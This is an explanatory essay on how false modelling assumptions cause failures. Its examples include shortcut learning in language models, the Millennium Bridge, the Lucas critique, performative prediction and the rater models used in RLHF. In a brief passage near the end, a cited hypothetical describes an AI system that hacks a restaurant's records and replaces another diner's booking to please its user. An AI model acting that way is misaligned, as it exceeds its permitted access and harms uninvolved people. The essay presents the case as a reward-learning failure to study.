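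Language models can learn shortcuts from grammar. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, trained the open model OLMo-2 further on facts, using a different sentence pattern for each topic. The largest version then completed 94% of the facts correctly when the prompt used the topic's own pattern, but only 40% when it used another topic's pattern. With the topic's own pattern, the score was still 93% after key words were replaced with their opposites, even though the prompt no longer made sense.

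The researchers had built that shortcut into the data, so they also looked for the problem in models without the extra training. On a task about the mood of tweets, the score of a smaller OLMo-2 model fell from 85% to 48% when the pattern changed. The score of Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model, did not fall, but it was only 33% to begin with.

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 exposed what looks like another shortcut. It asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most language models recommended walking, which is sensible for almost any other errand at that distance but leaves the car at home. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance for seven open-weight models. As it grew, the models switched from recommending walking to recommending driving, much as they did for a trip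 to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car only made them somewhat more likely to recommend driving at every distance.

Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch too heavy to carry into a lamp, removed the hidden obstacle and so reversed the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the obstacle was present, but it still answered as if the obstacle were there in 18% of the cases where it had been removed. GPT-5.4 made this mistake 31% of the time and human raters 10%. Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two kinds of question as well as the raters did.

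Newer models had come out by the end of 2026. The study also measured only the tested models' answers, and without access to their training data, nobody can tell whether a wrong answer came from a shortcut in those data or from a mistake in reasoning.

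## Systems assumed not to react to the model

Sometimes a model or design changes a part of the world that it treats as a fixed input, because that part responds to it. That part may be a crowd, the public, or an AI model that notices it is being tested (covered in a later section). By contrast, when a hospital buys a new type of camera, the data change whether or not anyone is using a model.

### The Millennium Bridge

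London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later. With up to 2,000 people on it at a time, it swayed from side to side so strongly that some had to hold on to the balustrades.

People push a bridge sideways with every step, but only about a tenth as hard as they push down. Engineers assumed that the sideways pushes of people walking out of step would mostly cancel. If that were right, the combined force would grow only with the square root of the number of walkers and would not depend on how the bridge moved.

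Arup, the firm that engineered the London Millennium Bridge, tested it with crowds in the summer of 2000. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two Arup engineers, reports that the average sideways force from each walker was kV, where V is the bridge's sideways speed and k is a constant. This force pushed the bridge in the direction it was already moving. Friction in a structure also produces a force proportional to V, but in the opposite direction, and this damping makes a sway die away. Each walker therefore cancelled some of the bridge's damping.

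The critical number of walkers is the number that cancels all of it. The damping force is 4πcfM × V, where f is the frequency of the sway, M is the mass that effectively moves, and c is the damping as a fraction of the amount that would just prevent any swinging. The force from N walkers is µkN × V. The factor µ allows for people near the ends of a span, where the deck hardly moves, and is 0.5 for a typical sway. Setting the two forces equal gives the formula in Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, another paper from Arup:

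N = 4πcfM/(µk).

Arup's tests gave a k of about 300 newtons for each metre per second. For one of the bridge's sideways motions, Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, use a frequency of 1.035 hertz, a mass of 113,000 kilograms and a damping equivalent to c = 0.02. The critical number is then

4π × 0.02 × 1.035 × 113,000 ÷ (0.5 × 300) ≈ 196.

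In the tests, the bridge began to lurch at around 165 people (Science News, *Why the wiggle in a crowd's walk can put a wobble in a bridge*). The agreement is only rough, because the damping is uncertain. Belykh and colleagues give no source for their damping figure, and Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) put the measured damping at around 1%, which would halve the critical number to 98. The comparison is also not independent, since k came from tests on the same bridge. The Pedro e Inês footbridge in Portugal provided a better check. White, Alexander and colleagues note in *Characterisation of crowd lateral dynamic forcing from full-scale measurements* (2020) that the London value of k correctly predicted how many people would set it swaying.

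A bridge gives little warning before the crowd reaches the critical number. With 2% damping, a small sway halves in about 5 seconds when the bridge is empty and in 23 seconds with 150 walkers. With 250 walkers, it doubles every 19 seconds until people can no longer walk normally. The Arup engineers concluded that a bridge's good record with smaller crowds does not show how it will behave above the critical number.

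The engineers considered making the bridge stiffer, so that it would sway too fast for walkers to drive it, but this would have required at least nine times the sideways stiffness. Instead they added damping, because the critical number of walkers rises in proportion to it. They installed 37 fluid-filled dampers, which had to raise the damping of the slowest sway above 20%. The bridge reopened in February 2002.

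### Whether the walkers have to fall into step

According to Arup, a slight chance sway makes it more comfortable to walk in time with the bridge, so people fall into step with it and push it further. *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, 2005) turned this into a mathematical model, using methods that biologists had developed for large groups of rhythmic cells. The model's equations have two solutions. In one, the bridge is still and the walkers are out of step. In the other, the bridge sways and many, but not all, of the walkers are locked to its rhythm. The second solution appears at a critical crowd size of about 160. The model also reproduces Arup's finding that the force is proportional to the bridge's speed.

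Belykh and colleagues argue that falling into step is a result of the swaying, not its cause. When two people's steps mirror each other on a still bridge, their sideways pushes cancel. If the deck moves left during the step, one person's leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's becomes more tilted and pushes more. The difference is a force to the left, the direction of the movement. People who are out of step can therefore add energy to the sway just by keeping their balance.

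The simulations covered three kinds of walker: one that could not fall into step, one with a weak tendency to do so and one with a strong tendency. In all three, the sway grew sharply once the walkers had cancelled the bridge's damping. The walkers that could fall into step did so afterwards.

Evidence from real bridges mostly supports this account. About 30 are known to have swayed sideways under crowds, and hardly any of the reports contain direct evidence that people walked in step. The most definitive study estimated that 20% of the crowd walked in step. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd set off two sideways motions at once, and neither matched the average walking rhythm. White and colleagues later sent a smaller crowd across the same bridge and found that walkers reduced the damping even when the sway was slight, although some of their measurements were uncertain.

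Arup's own tests also fit the newer theory. The effect appeared at 0.48 hertz, about half the rate at which people normally sway as they walk. Low and Burnton say that people at that frequency followed a snaking path, as passengers do on a ship, while their steps could remain quick. But the bridge did not always start to sway as soon as the crowd passed the critical number. Low and Burnton took this as a sign that walking stays random until something triggers a larger movement.

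The newer theory also has a weak point, because its walkers destabilize the bridge if they balance relative to the solid ground but can steady it if they balance relative to the moving deck. The few experiments give some support to the first assumption. Allan McRobie, an engineer at Cambridge, co-wrote both the 2005 and the 2021 papers, but not everyone has changed their mind. *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* still says that the crowd locked into step with the bridge.

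On either account, the designers wrongly treated the walkers as a load that the bridge could not influence. The dispute matters for other bridges. If the sway grows only when people fall into step with it, a bridge that sways at 0.4 hertz is safe, because nobody would slow their steps that much. If the sway can grow just from people keeping their balance, that bridge needs extra damping too.

### The Lucas critique

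Economists had a similar problem with the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. The large forecasting models of the 1960s and 1970s implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that such models could not be used to choose a policy. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, summarizes his argument that once a government tries to exploit a relationship economists have estimated from past data, it cannot rely on that relationship to last. Lucas acknowledged that the idea was not entirely new, since he was building on an argument about inflation by Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps.

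Employers and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap compared with what firms earn from their products, and firms hire more people. Suppose that

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in per cent. For many years, inflation varies at random around 2%, and people expect 2%. An economist who plots the data will find a straight line,

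unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation,

and it will fit perfectly. It suggests that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 4%.

If the government tries this, it works at first. But people soon learn to expect 6% inflation and agree on higher wages, and unemployment goes back to 6%, with inflation now three times as high as before. To get unemployment back to 4%, the government would have to surprise everyone again with inflation of 10%.

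The line failed because it treated 7 as a constant, when the true value was 6 plus half of expected inflation, which depends on policy. More data from the years of 2% inflation would still have given 7, with no pattern in the residuals.

One remedy is to put people's expectations into the model and let them change with the policy. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* did this with two existing models of the US economy to simulate different rates of money supply growth. It assumed that people form their expectations rationally, which is also an idealization and is the subject of the next section.

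The remedy that Lucas recommended with Thomas Sargent is open to Lucas's own criticism, according to a proof by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Grossman cites in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*. Grossman proposes modelling how policymakers choose as well, instead of treating policy as set outside the model.

Economists also disagree about how much the critique explains. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together, as one would expect if people had learned to anticipate inflation. Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas was criticizing, tested whether people's behaviour had changed when policy did, and doubted that such changes in behaviour were the main cause.

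### Performative prediction

A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default will charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. They replace the single fixed distribution of the i.i.d. assumption with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ.

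Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit a new model to those data and deploy that. A model is performatively stable if retraining gives the same model, which means it is the best model for the data that result from deploying it.

Suppose a bank gives all its applicants the same predicted default rate, θ, and sets its interest rate accordingly. If the bank predicted no defaults, 6% of borrowers would default. Each percentage point in the prediction adds 0.4 points:

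actual default rate = 6 + 0.4θ.

The bank starts with a prediction of 6%, and 8.4% of borrowers default. It retrains its model and predicts 8.4%, and 9.36% default. The next default rates are 9.74% and 9.90%, and they approach 10%, where the prediction and the outcome agree. Each round of retraining shrinks the distance to 10% to 40% of its previous size. If each additional point in the prediction added one point or more to the default rate, the prediction would climb until it reached 100%.

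Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose that changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors, and let β be the maximum rate at which its slope can change. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

For squared error, as in the bank example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their conditions does not hold.

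A stable model is not necessarily a good one. When the bank predicts a 10% chance of default, it is right on average, and testing the model on the latest data would reveal no problem. But the prediction leads the bank to charge a high interest rate, which causes four of those ten percentage points of defaults. If the bank always predicted zero, only 6% of borrowers would default. The average squared error would also be lower, at 0.06 instead of 0.09, because there would be fewer defaults.

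In another of their examples, retraining never settles on a prediction. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½, and 1 if it is lower. The same happens to the navigation app with the empty side street if it predicts jams there, because drivers avoid the street when it predicts a jam and fill it when it does not. If the app retrains on the latest outcome, it will predict a jam, then no jam, then a jam again, and will be wrong every time. No prediction is stable, because drivers' behaviour changes abruptly at ½.

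The app would do better if it moved its prediction only slightly towards each new outcome, and by less each time. The prediction would then settle around ½, with the street jammed on some days and clear on others. More generally, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a learning method converges to performative stability, however abruptly the data respond, if its average loss comes to match that of the best single model in hindsight. For the app, this must mean stability on average over a series of predictions, since no single prediction is stable.

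Perdomo and colleagues still assume that D(θ) itself does not change over time, so the same model always produces the same data. People who learn from experience can violate this assumption. In the inflation example, the same policy of 6% inflation gave 4% unemployment in the first year and 6% unemployment once people had come to expect the inflation.

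## People modelled as rational choosers

When economists added people's expectations to their models of inflation, they usually assumed that people form those expectations rationally. In economics, a rational agent can compare any two options, never prefers A to B and B to C but C to A, and always picks the best option it can afford. If outcomes are uncertain, it picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

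Real people often break the rules of rational choice. But even if everyone followed them, economists could still go wrong by treating a whole population as one rational person.

### Two rational shoppers

Suppose two neighbours each spend £12 a week on bread and eggs. One always buys six loaves first and spends the rest on eggs. The other always buys six boxes of eggs first and spends the rest on bread. The table shows what they buy at two sets of prices.

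| | Bread £1, eggs £2 | Bread £2, eggs £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread lover | 6 loaves, 3 boxes | 6 loaves, 0 boxes |
| Egg lover | 0 loaves, 6 boxes | 3 loaves, 6 boxes |
| Together | 6 loaves, 9 boxes | 9 loaves, 6 boxes |

Each neighbour chooses consistently, but together they buy more of whichever food costs more. No single rational shopper with £24 would do this. A shopper who paid £24 for six loaves and nine boxes at the first prices, when nine loaves and six boxes cost only £21, must prefer the basket with more boxes. At the second prices, that preferred basket costs £21, yet the shopper pays £24 for the other one.

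In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that individual rationality implies little about a market's excess demand, the amount people want to buy minus the amount they want to sell. If all consumers are rational, excess demand changes continuously with prices and depends only on relative prices, and the total value of what people want to buy equals the total value of what they want to sell. If there are at least as many consumers as goods, and prices close to zero are left aside, rationality implies nothing more. Rational consumers could therefore produce almost any pattern of demand, including one with several equilibrium prices or one in which prices never settle.

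The theorem does not show that real crowds behave this strangely. A crowd acts like one rational person if everyone would spend an extra pound in the same way. The neighbours would not, because at the first prices one would spend it on eggs and the other on bread.

Many macroeconomists nevertheless modelled all of a country's households as one, called the representative agent. In 1992 the economist Alan Kirman argued that this idea "deserves a decent burial". He pointed out that even when a group's choices look like those of one rational person, that imaginary person can prefer a policy that every real person in the group dislikes.

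The criticism grew after the financial crisis of 2008. A model with a single household cannot represent homeowners who default on their mortgages, because the household would be borrowing from itself. In 2010 Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate, told a committee of the US Congress that the popular models treated the economy as one consistent person carrying out a long-term plan. At the same hearing, the economist V. V. Chari replied that newer models already included many kinds of people.

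Changing this assumption can change how a policy seems to work. In a model with a representative household, an interest rate cut raises spending almost entirely because the household decides to save less. In a model that Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante published in 2018, households differ in wealth, and most of the effect comes from higher earnings, which households with few savings quickly spend.

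### Friedman's defence

Milton Friedman defended unrealistic assumptions in 1953, arguing that economists should judge a theory by its predictions. He gave the example of an expert billiard player who knows no physics. Assuming that the player calculates the angles perfectly still predicts his shots well. Similarly, firms may behave as if they maximized profit, because firms that fail to do so go bankrupt.

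The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that this is like buying a used car after a test drive without looking under the bonnet. The test drive may be enough if the buyer will only drive on similar roads, but the state of the engine matters for a trip across a desert. O'Hagan's straight line predicted a machine's work well within the measured range and badly outside it, so it would pass Friedman's test until someone used it at higher effort.

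Friedman's defence also requires a prediction that someone can check. An economist can compare a sales forecast with actual sales. But AI developers often use the same model of a rational person to infer what people want, which nobody can observe directly.

### Learning goals from choices

In inverse reinforcement learning, a computer watches someone act and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how much the person wants it. This requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. The simplest is that they always choose the best action. Under the more forgiving Boltzmann rule, they choose option i with a probability proportional to

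e^(βRᵢ),

where Rᵢ is the option's reward and β measures how consistently the person picks better options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option.

Suppose a commuter values cycling at 3, the bus at 2 and walking at 0. With β = 1, the three weights are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so she cycles on 70.5% of days, takes the bus on 26.0% and walks on 3.5%. With β = 2, she cycles on 87.9% of days. A computer can calculate from the first set of percentages that cycling is worth 1 more to her than the bus, because the natural logarithm of 70.5/26.0 is 1.

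With only two options, the Boltzmann rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which developers use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of a chatbot's answers, and the developer trains a reward model to give each answer a score r such that

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. If 73% of raters prefer A to B, A's score is 1 higher than B's. If 88% prefer B to C, B's score is 2 higher than C's. A's score is then 3 higher than C's, so the model predicts that 95% will prefer A to C. Economists call the same formula the binary logit model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

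Both rules treat mistakes as random noise around one fixed set of wants. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) defends this assumption because it reflects how people make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal. But some mistakes follow a pattern. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a rater may prefer a longer answer because it seems more helpful, or reward a confident answer that is wrong. More ratings of this kind would only give the reward model stronger evidence that people want long, confident answers.

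### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that people's goals and their irrationality cannot both be learned from their behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

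For example, a man who eats cake every evening may love cake and choose well. He may also hate it and always choose the worst option available, or not care what he eats and follow a fixed routine. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching him for longer will not show which is correct.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity either. Reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner adds very little to the description, so "loves cake and chooses well" and "hates cake and chooses badly" are about equally simple. The simplest descriptions include absurd ones, such as that a person wants exactly what he does at every moment and never makes a mistake. A realistic description has to include many details about human biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social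 security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved the result about reversed signs, but argued only informally that a realistic description must be complicated. They also note that people often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally. People must therefore share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour, and a computer would need some of these too.

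### Harmless and harmful errors

Every usable behavioural model will be somewhat wrong, so developers need to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2022) identified these errors for the standard models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under the Boltzmann rule, a wrong β is harmless. If the commuter's β is really 2 and the computer assumes 1, it infers rewards twice as large as hers but still ranks every plan correctly. Even if she does not follow the Boltzmann rule, the computer will find her best plan, provided that she takes every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. By contrast, a model that assumes perfect choice is not robust to any error in that assumption.

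A wrong discount rate is much more harmful. The discount rate γ is the number that multiplies a reward's value for each year of delay. Suppose a woman values a small prize at 10 and a large one at 20, with γ = 0.9. If she has to wait ten years for the large prize, it is worth 20 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 7, to her now, so she tends to take the small one. A computer that assumes γ = 0.97 will fit the same choices by giving the large prize a value of 7/0.97¹⁰, or about 9.5. It will then offer her the small prize even when she could have either immediately.

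In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that however small the error in γ, there are reward functions for which the computer will learn something nearly unrelated to what the person wants. This is a worst case over every possible reward function, and they note that ruling some out in advance might avoid it. Their measure also ignores how strongly a person cares. Two people who choose tea 50.1% and 49.9% of the time behave almost identically, but the measure counts their preferences as exact opposites.

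Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) came to a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also began with a bad case. For any set of observed actions in a problem with continuous actions, they could construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose goals the computer gets badly wrong. This person departs from the model only at the actions the computer observes. Real biases are unlikely to match the data so precisely.

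They then assumed that the probability of each action depends on the person's goals in a smooth, single-peaked way. Under that condition,

average squared error in the goals ≤ (2/c) × error in the behavioural model,

where c measures how sharply the peak curves, and the error in the model is the average difference between its predicted probabilities and the person's real ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Halving the model's error then halves the limit on the error in the goals.

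Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated biases and with ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they reached the landing pad. The computer's estimate of where they wanted to land improved steadily as the researchers made its model of their behaviour more accurate. This is encouraging, but the position of the pad, a single number, was the only unknown part of the goal.

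The type of bias seems to matter more than its exact strength. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) inferred people's goals much less accurately when it assumed Boltzmann choice for people who had a different bias. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann choice.

### A voting rule that nobody chose

RLHF has the problem of the two neighbours as well as the problem of irrational choice, because developers usually pool many people's ratings and fit one set of scores to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity.

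They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, with 80% of its users from richer families and 20% from poorer ones. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose the information is worth 10 to each poorer student and −1 to each richer student, whose time it wastes. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2, so the chatbot should show it. But 80% of the ratings go against showing it, so the Bradley–Terry model scores showing it 1.4 lower than leaving it out, and the chatbot learns not to mention the grant.

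The learned scores follow the majority when there are two options, but may not when there are three or more. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two raters prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. If the developer collects every comparison equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The table compares the raters' real preferences with those the scores imply.

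| Comparison | Raters | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |

Three of the five raters rank blue first, so it beats every other colour head to head, but red gets the highest score. At the best fit, each option's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number. Expected wins rise with score, so the option with the most wins overall must have the highest score. Red wins 70% of its comparisons on average, and blue wins 60%.

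Ranking options by their average share of wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry scores produce this ranking when the data are unlimited and every pair is equally common. A developer who uses these scores may therefore be using the Borda count without knowing it, along with its known weaknesses. For example, if the developer removes green, which nobody ranks first, blue wins. Raters can also gain by lying about their preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cautions that the rule is harder to see in practice, because developers have few comparisons for each question and the reward model has to generalize from one question to another.

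Hidden context is sometimes harmless. If it adds the same kind of random noise to every option, the scores rank the options by their average value to people, as one would want. Inconsistent raters can even help, because how often someone picks an option then shows how much she cares. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a limit on the damage for raters who follow the Boltzmann rule and value options between 0 and 1. The best option is worth at most

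((β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)))²

times as much on average as the Borda winner. This is 1.17 for β = 1 and 6.4 for β = 5, and it keeps growing as raters become more consistent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found the problem in real data. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some raters judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. The team trained reward models on each set of judgments and on both together, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the combined model. For the combined model, the hidden context was which question each rater had answered.

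### Replacements for the simple rater

One remedy is to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. Answers that raters disagree on get a wide range, and a cautious developer can train the chatbot on the low end. With the most successful version, Siththaranjan's team reduced the preference for harmful answers from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

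Maura-Rivero and colleagues instead replace the voting rule. Their method trains a chatbot to give answers that a majority would prefer to any alternative, and to vary its answers when majority preferences are circular. It returns blue in the colour example, and in their experiments it followed majorities more reliably than standard RLHF. But it would still omit the Pell Grant, since 80% of users prefer answers without it. No method can solve that problem from comparisons alone, because comparisons do not show how much each person cares.

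Developers could also learn separate scores for different people, as *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* describes. This may require more than comparisons of two answers. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), developers need rankings of at least three answers to find out which types of rater exist.

Several newer methods let the raters' reliability vary. This makes sense because unreliable raters can bias the results as well as add noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people who rated inconsistently tended to judge content as less harmful than consistent raters did. Using only the consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts.

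Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the chance D that a cognitive bias explains the rater's choice, and then

β = 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and counts almost fully, while one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02 and hardly counts. The team trained models on data in which three out of four labels favoured the biased answer. The resulting models chose the unbiased answer significantly more often than models trained in the usual way, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, the researchers had created the biased labels themselves, from questions designed to trigger known biases. Real ratings rarely come with a correct answer, and the language model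 that looks for biases may share some of them.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) instead estimates a β for each rater together with the scores, and allows β to be negative for someone who tends to pick the worse answer. The model's predictions depend only on β times the difference in scores, so reversing the sign of every β and every score fits the data equally well. This is a simple form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Choosing between the two fits requires a further assumption, such as that most raters are trying to pick the better answer.

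Other researchers question whether raters have settled preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who is still learning what she likes and gets closer to the truth over time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a rater who must choose between two answers she cannot compare. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which will look irrational although she has made no mistake. They propose allowing preferences to be incomplete and having the AI system track its uncertainty.

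Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her work at Google DeepMind, recommends that reward models stay uncertain about what people want. This would stop them from inferring too much from an accidental pattern, such as a few emojis in popular answers. But she says the model will still learn the wrong goal if people consistently approve of things they would reject with full information. In her example, a user asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the restaurant's records and replaces someone else's booking, and the user, who sees only the reservation, gives a thumbs up.

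### Why developers still use the simple model

Despite these problems, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes Bradley–Terry as the basis of the most common way to train a reward model, and RLHF has helped to produce chatbots that many people find useful. Friedman's defence applies here too, and it is partly convincing. Developers can collect pairwise comparisons cheaply, and a reward model only has to rank answers well enough to improve the chatbot. On many questions, nearly all raters want the same thing, such as a correct and clear answer, so the voting rule used to combine their ratings hardly matters.

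The defence is weakest where people want different things or make the same mistake, because the usual test cannot detect either problem. If the company with the college chatbot tests its reward model on new ratings from the same users, the model will match 80% of the ratings about the Pell Grant. No other model could do better on that question, even one that showed the information. To find the mistake, the company would have to ask its users about their circumstances or find out how much the grant matters to them.

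## How a failure is traced to one assumption

A prediction usually rests on many assumptions, so when it fails, the modeller learns only that at least one of them is false. Jones (2013), in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, gives the example of Uranus, which did not follow the orbit astronomers had calculated for it. Newton's law of gravitation could have been wrong, but so could the assumption that no planet lay beyond Uranus. Astronomers dropped the second assumption, calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. They later tried to explain an error in Mercury's calculated orbit in the same way, with a planet even closer to the sun, but nobody found one. This time the false assumption was Newton's law, and Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the error in 1915.

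### Four tests

The failures of point charges, thin cylinders, satellites and loan models suggest four tests for finding the faulty assumption.

The limit test is to make the idealized quantity slightly less ideal and see whether the answer changes abruptly. Without friction, Explorer 1 would have kept spinning about its long axis forever, but any friction, however weak, would eventually make it tumble.

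The physicist Pierre Duhem gave a reason for this test more than a century ago. Because physicists never know that a model's assumptions hold exactly, he argued, a conclusion is useless to them unless it stays approximately true when the assumptions are only approximately true. Fletcher (2020), in *The Principle of Stability*, turns this into the general rule that a property of a model is evidence about the world only if all sufficiently similar models share it.

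Duhem's example came from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who in 1898 studied a particle sliding without friction over a surface shaped like a bull's head, with the horns and ears stretched to infinity. Some paths stay near the head forever and others run off to infinity. Hadamard showed that an arbitrarily small change in the starting position or velocity can turn one kind of path into the other. A physicist therefore cannot predict which path a real particle will take, however precisely they measure its starting state.

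An idealization can pass the limit test and still make a model fail. A cylinder with extremely shallow dents is almost as strong as a perfect one, so strength does not jump as the dents shrink to nothing, but dents of ordinary depth can remove most of the cylinder's strength. The modeller therefore also has to relax the assumption by a realistic amount.

In the replacement test, the modeller substitutes a better primitive and checks whether the error disappears without any new tuning. When Gralla and colleagues replaced the point charge with a small extended body, the runaway solutions disappeared without any new number to fit. The test rules out new tuning because an adjustable number can cancel almost any error. Astronomers could choose the mass and distance of an unseen planet to fit Mercury's orbit, while general relativity gave the right orbit with nothing to adjust. They had also chosen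 Neptune's mass and distance to fit the orbit of Uranus, but they could then check with a telescope that Neptune was there.

The patch test involves looking at the corrections people have already made to a model. A model with a wrong basic assumption tends to need more and more corrections, and the old ones fail on new cases. Traders who used the Gaussian copula, for example, needed different correlations for different tranches of the same pool of loans. But some corrections are harmless. The van der Waals equation adds two constants to the ideal gas law, and for a given gas the same values work over a wide range of pressures and temperatures. A failed correction also shows only that something is missing, not what it is.

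In the scale test, the modeller checks whether the errors appear at the scale where the omitted structure should matter. The thinner a cylinder's wall is compared with its radius, the further its real strength falls below the calculated strength, as expected if small dents are the cause. Jones describes a similar pattern for Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two charges as if they were points. Two metal balls with the same kind of charge repel each other at a distance, as the law implies, but can attract when very close. The errors appear once the balls are no longer small compared with the distance between them, so their size is the obvious suspect. This evidence is only circumstantial, because several omissions can start to matter at the same scale. In a highly compressed gas, for example, both the size of the molecules and the forces between them matter.

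A modeller can apply the limit test before anything has gone wrong, but the patch and scale tests require a record of errors. The replacement test requires someone to think of a better primitive first.

### Whether idealizations deserve the blame

Some philosophers of science doubt that anyone can single out one idealization in this way. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that many models do not divide into accurate parts that account for their success and inaccurate parts that distort only unimportant details. To derive the speeds of molecules in an ideal gas, physicists assume that the molecules move at random, never interact and have statistically independent velocities. The derivation uses statistical methods that require these false assumptions, so Rice sees no accurate part of the model that could be separated from them.

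Another of his examples is the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics. If a gene has two variants with shares p and q, the three possible pairs occur in every later generation in the proportions

p², 2pq and q².

If the first variant has frequency p = 0.6, the model predicts that 36% of the population has two copies of it, 48% has one copy of each variant and 16% has two copies of the second. The model assumes an infinite population that mates at random, with no mutation, migration or natural selection. Rice points out that such factors matter in real populations, so the model distorts important features as well as unimportant ones.

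He is right about that, but a biologist can still find out what one of these assumptions does by comparing two versions of the model. Suppose the population has N members instead of infinitely many. Chance then typically changes p by about

√(pq/2N)

from one generation to the next. With p = 0.6, this is about 0.05 for 50 members and 0.005 for 5,000. For a large population, the assumption is therefore harmless over one generation. Over very many generations it is not, because the changes add up until one variant disappears, unless mutation or migration brings it back.

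Such comparisons are much less informative when several assumptions fail together. In the mortgage crisis, the default rates and the correlations were both wrong, and people still disagree about how much of the failure was due to the copula. Rice's objection is strongest in cases like this, though he accepts that some models can be separated into parts.

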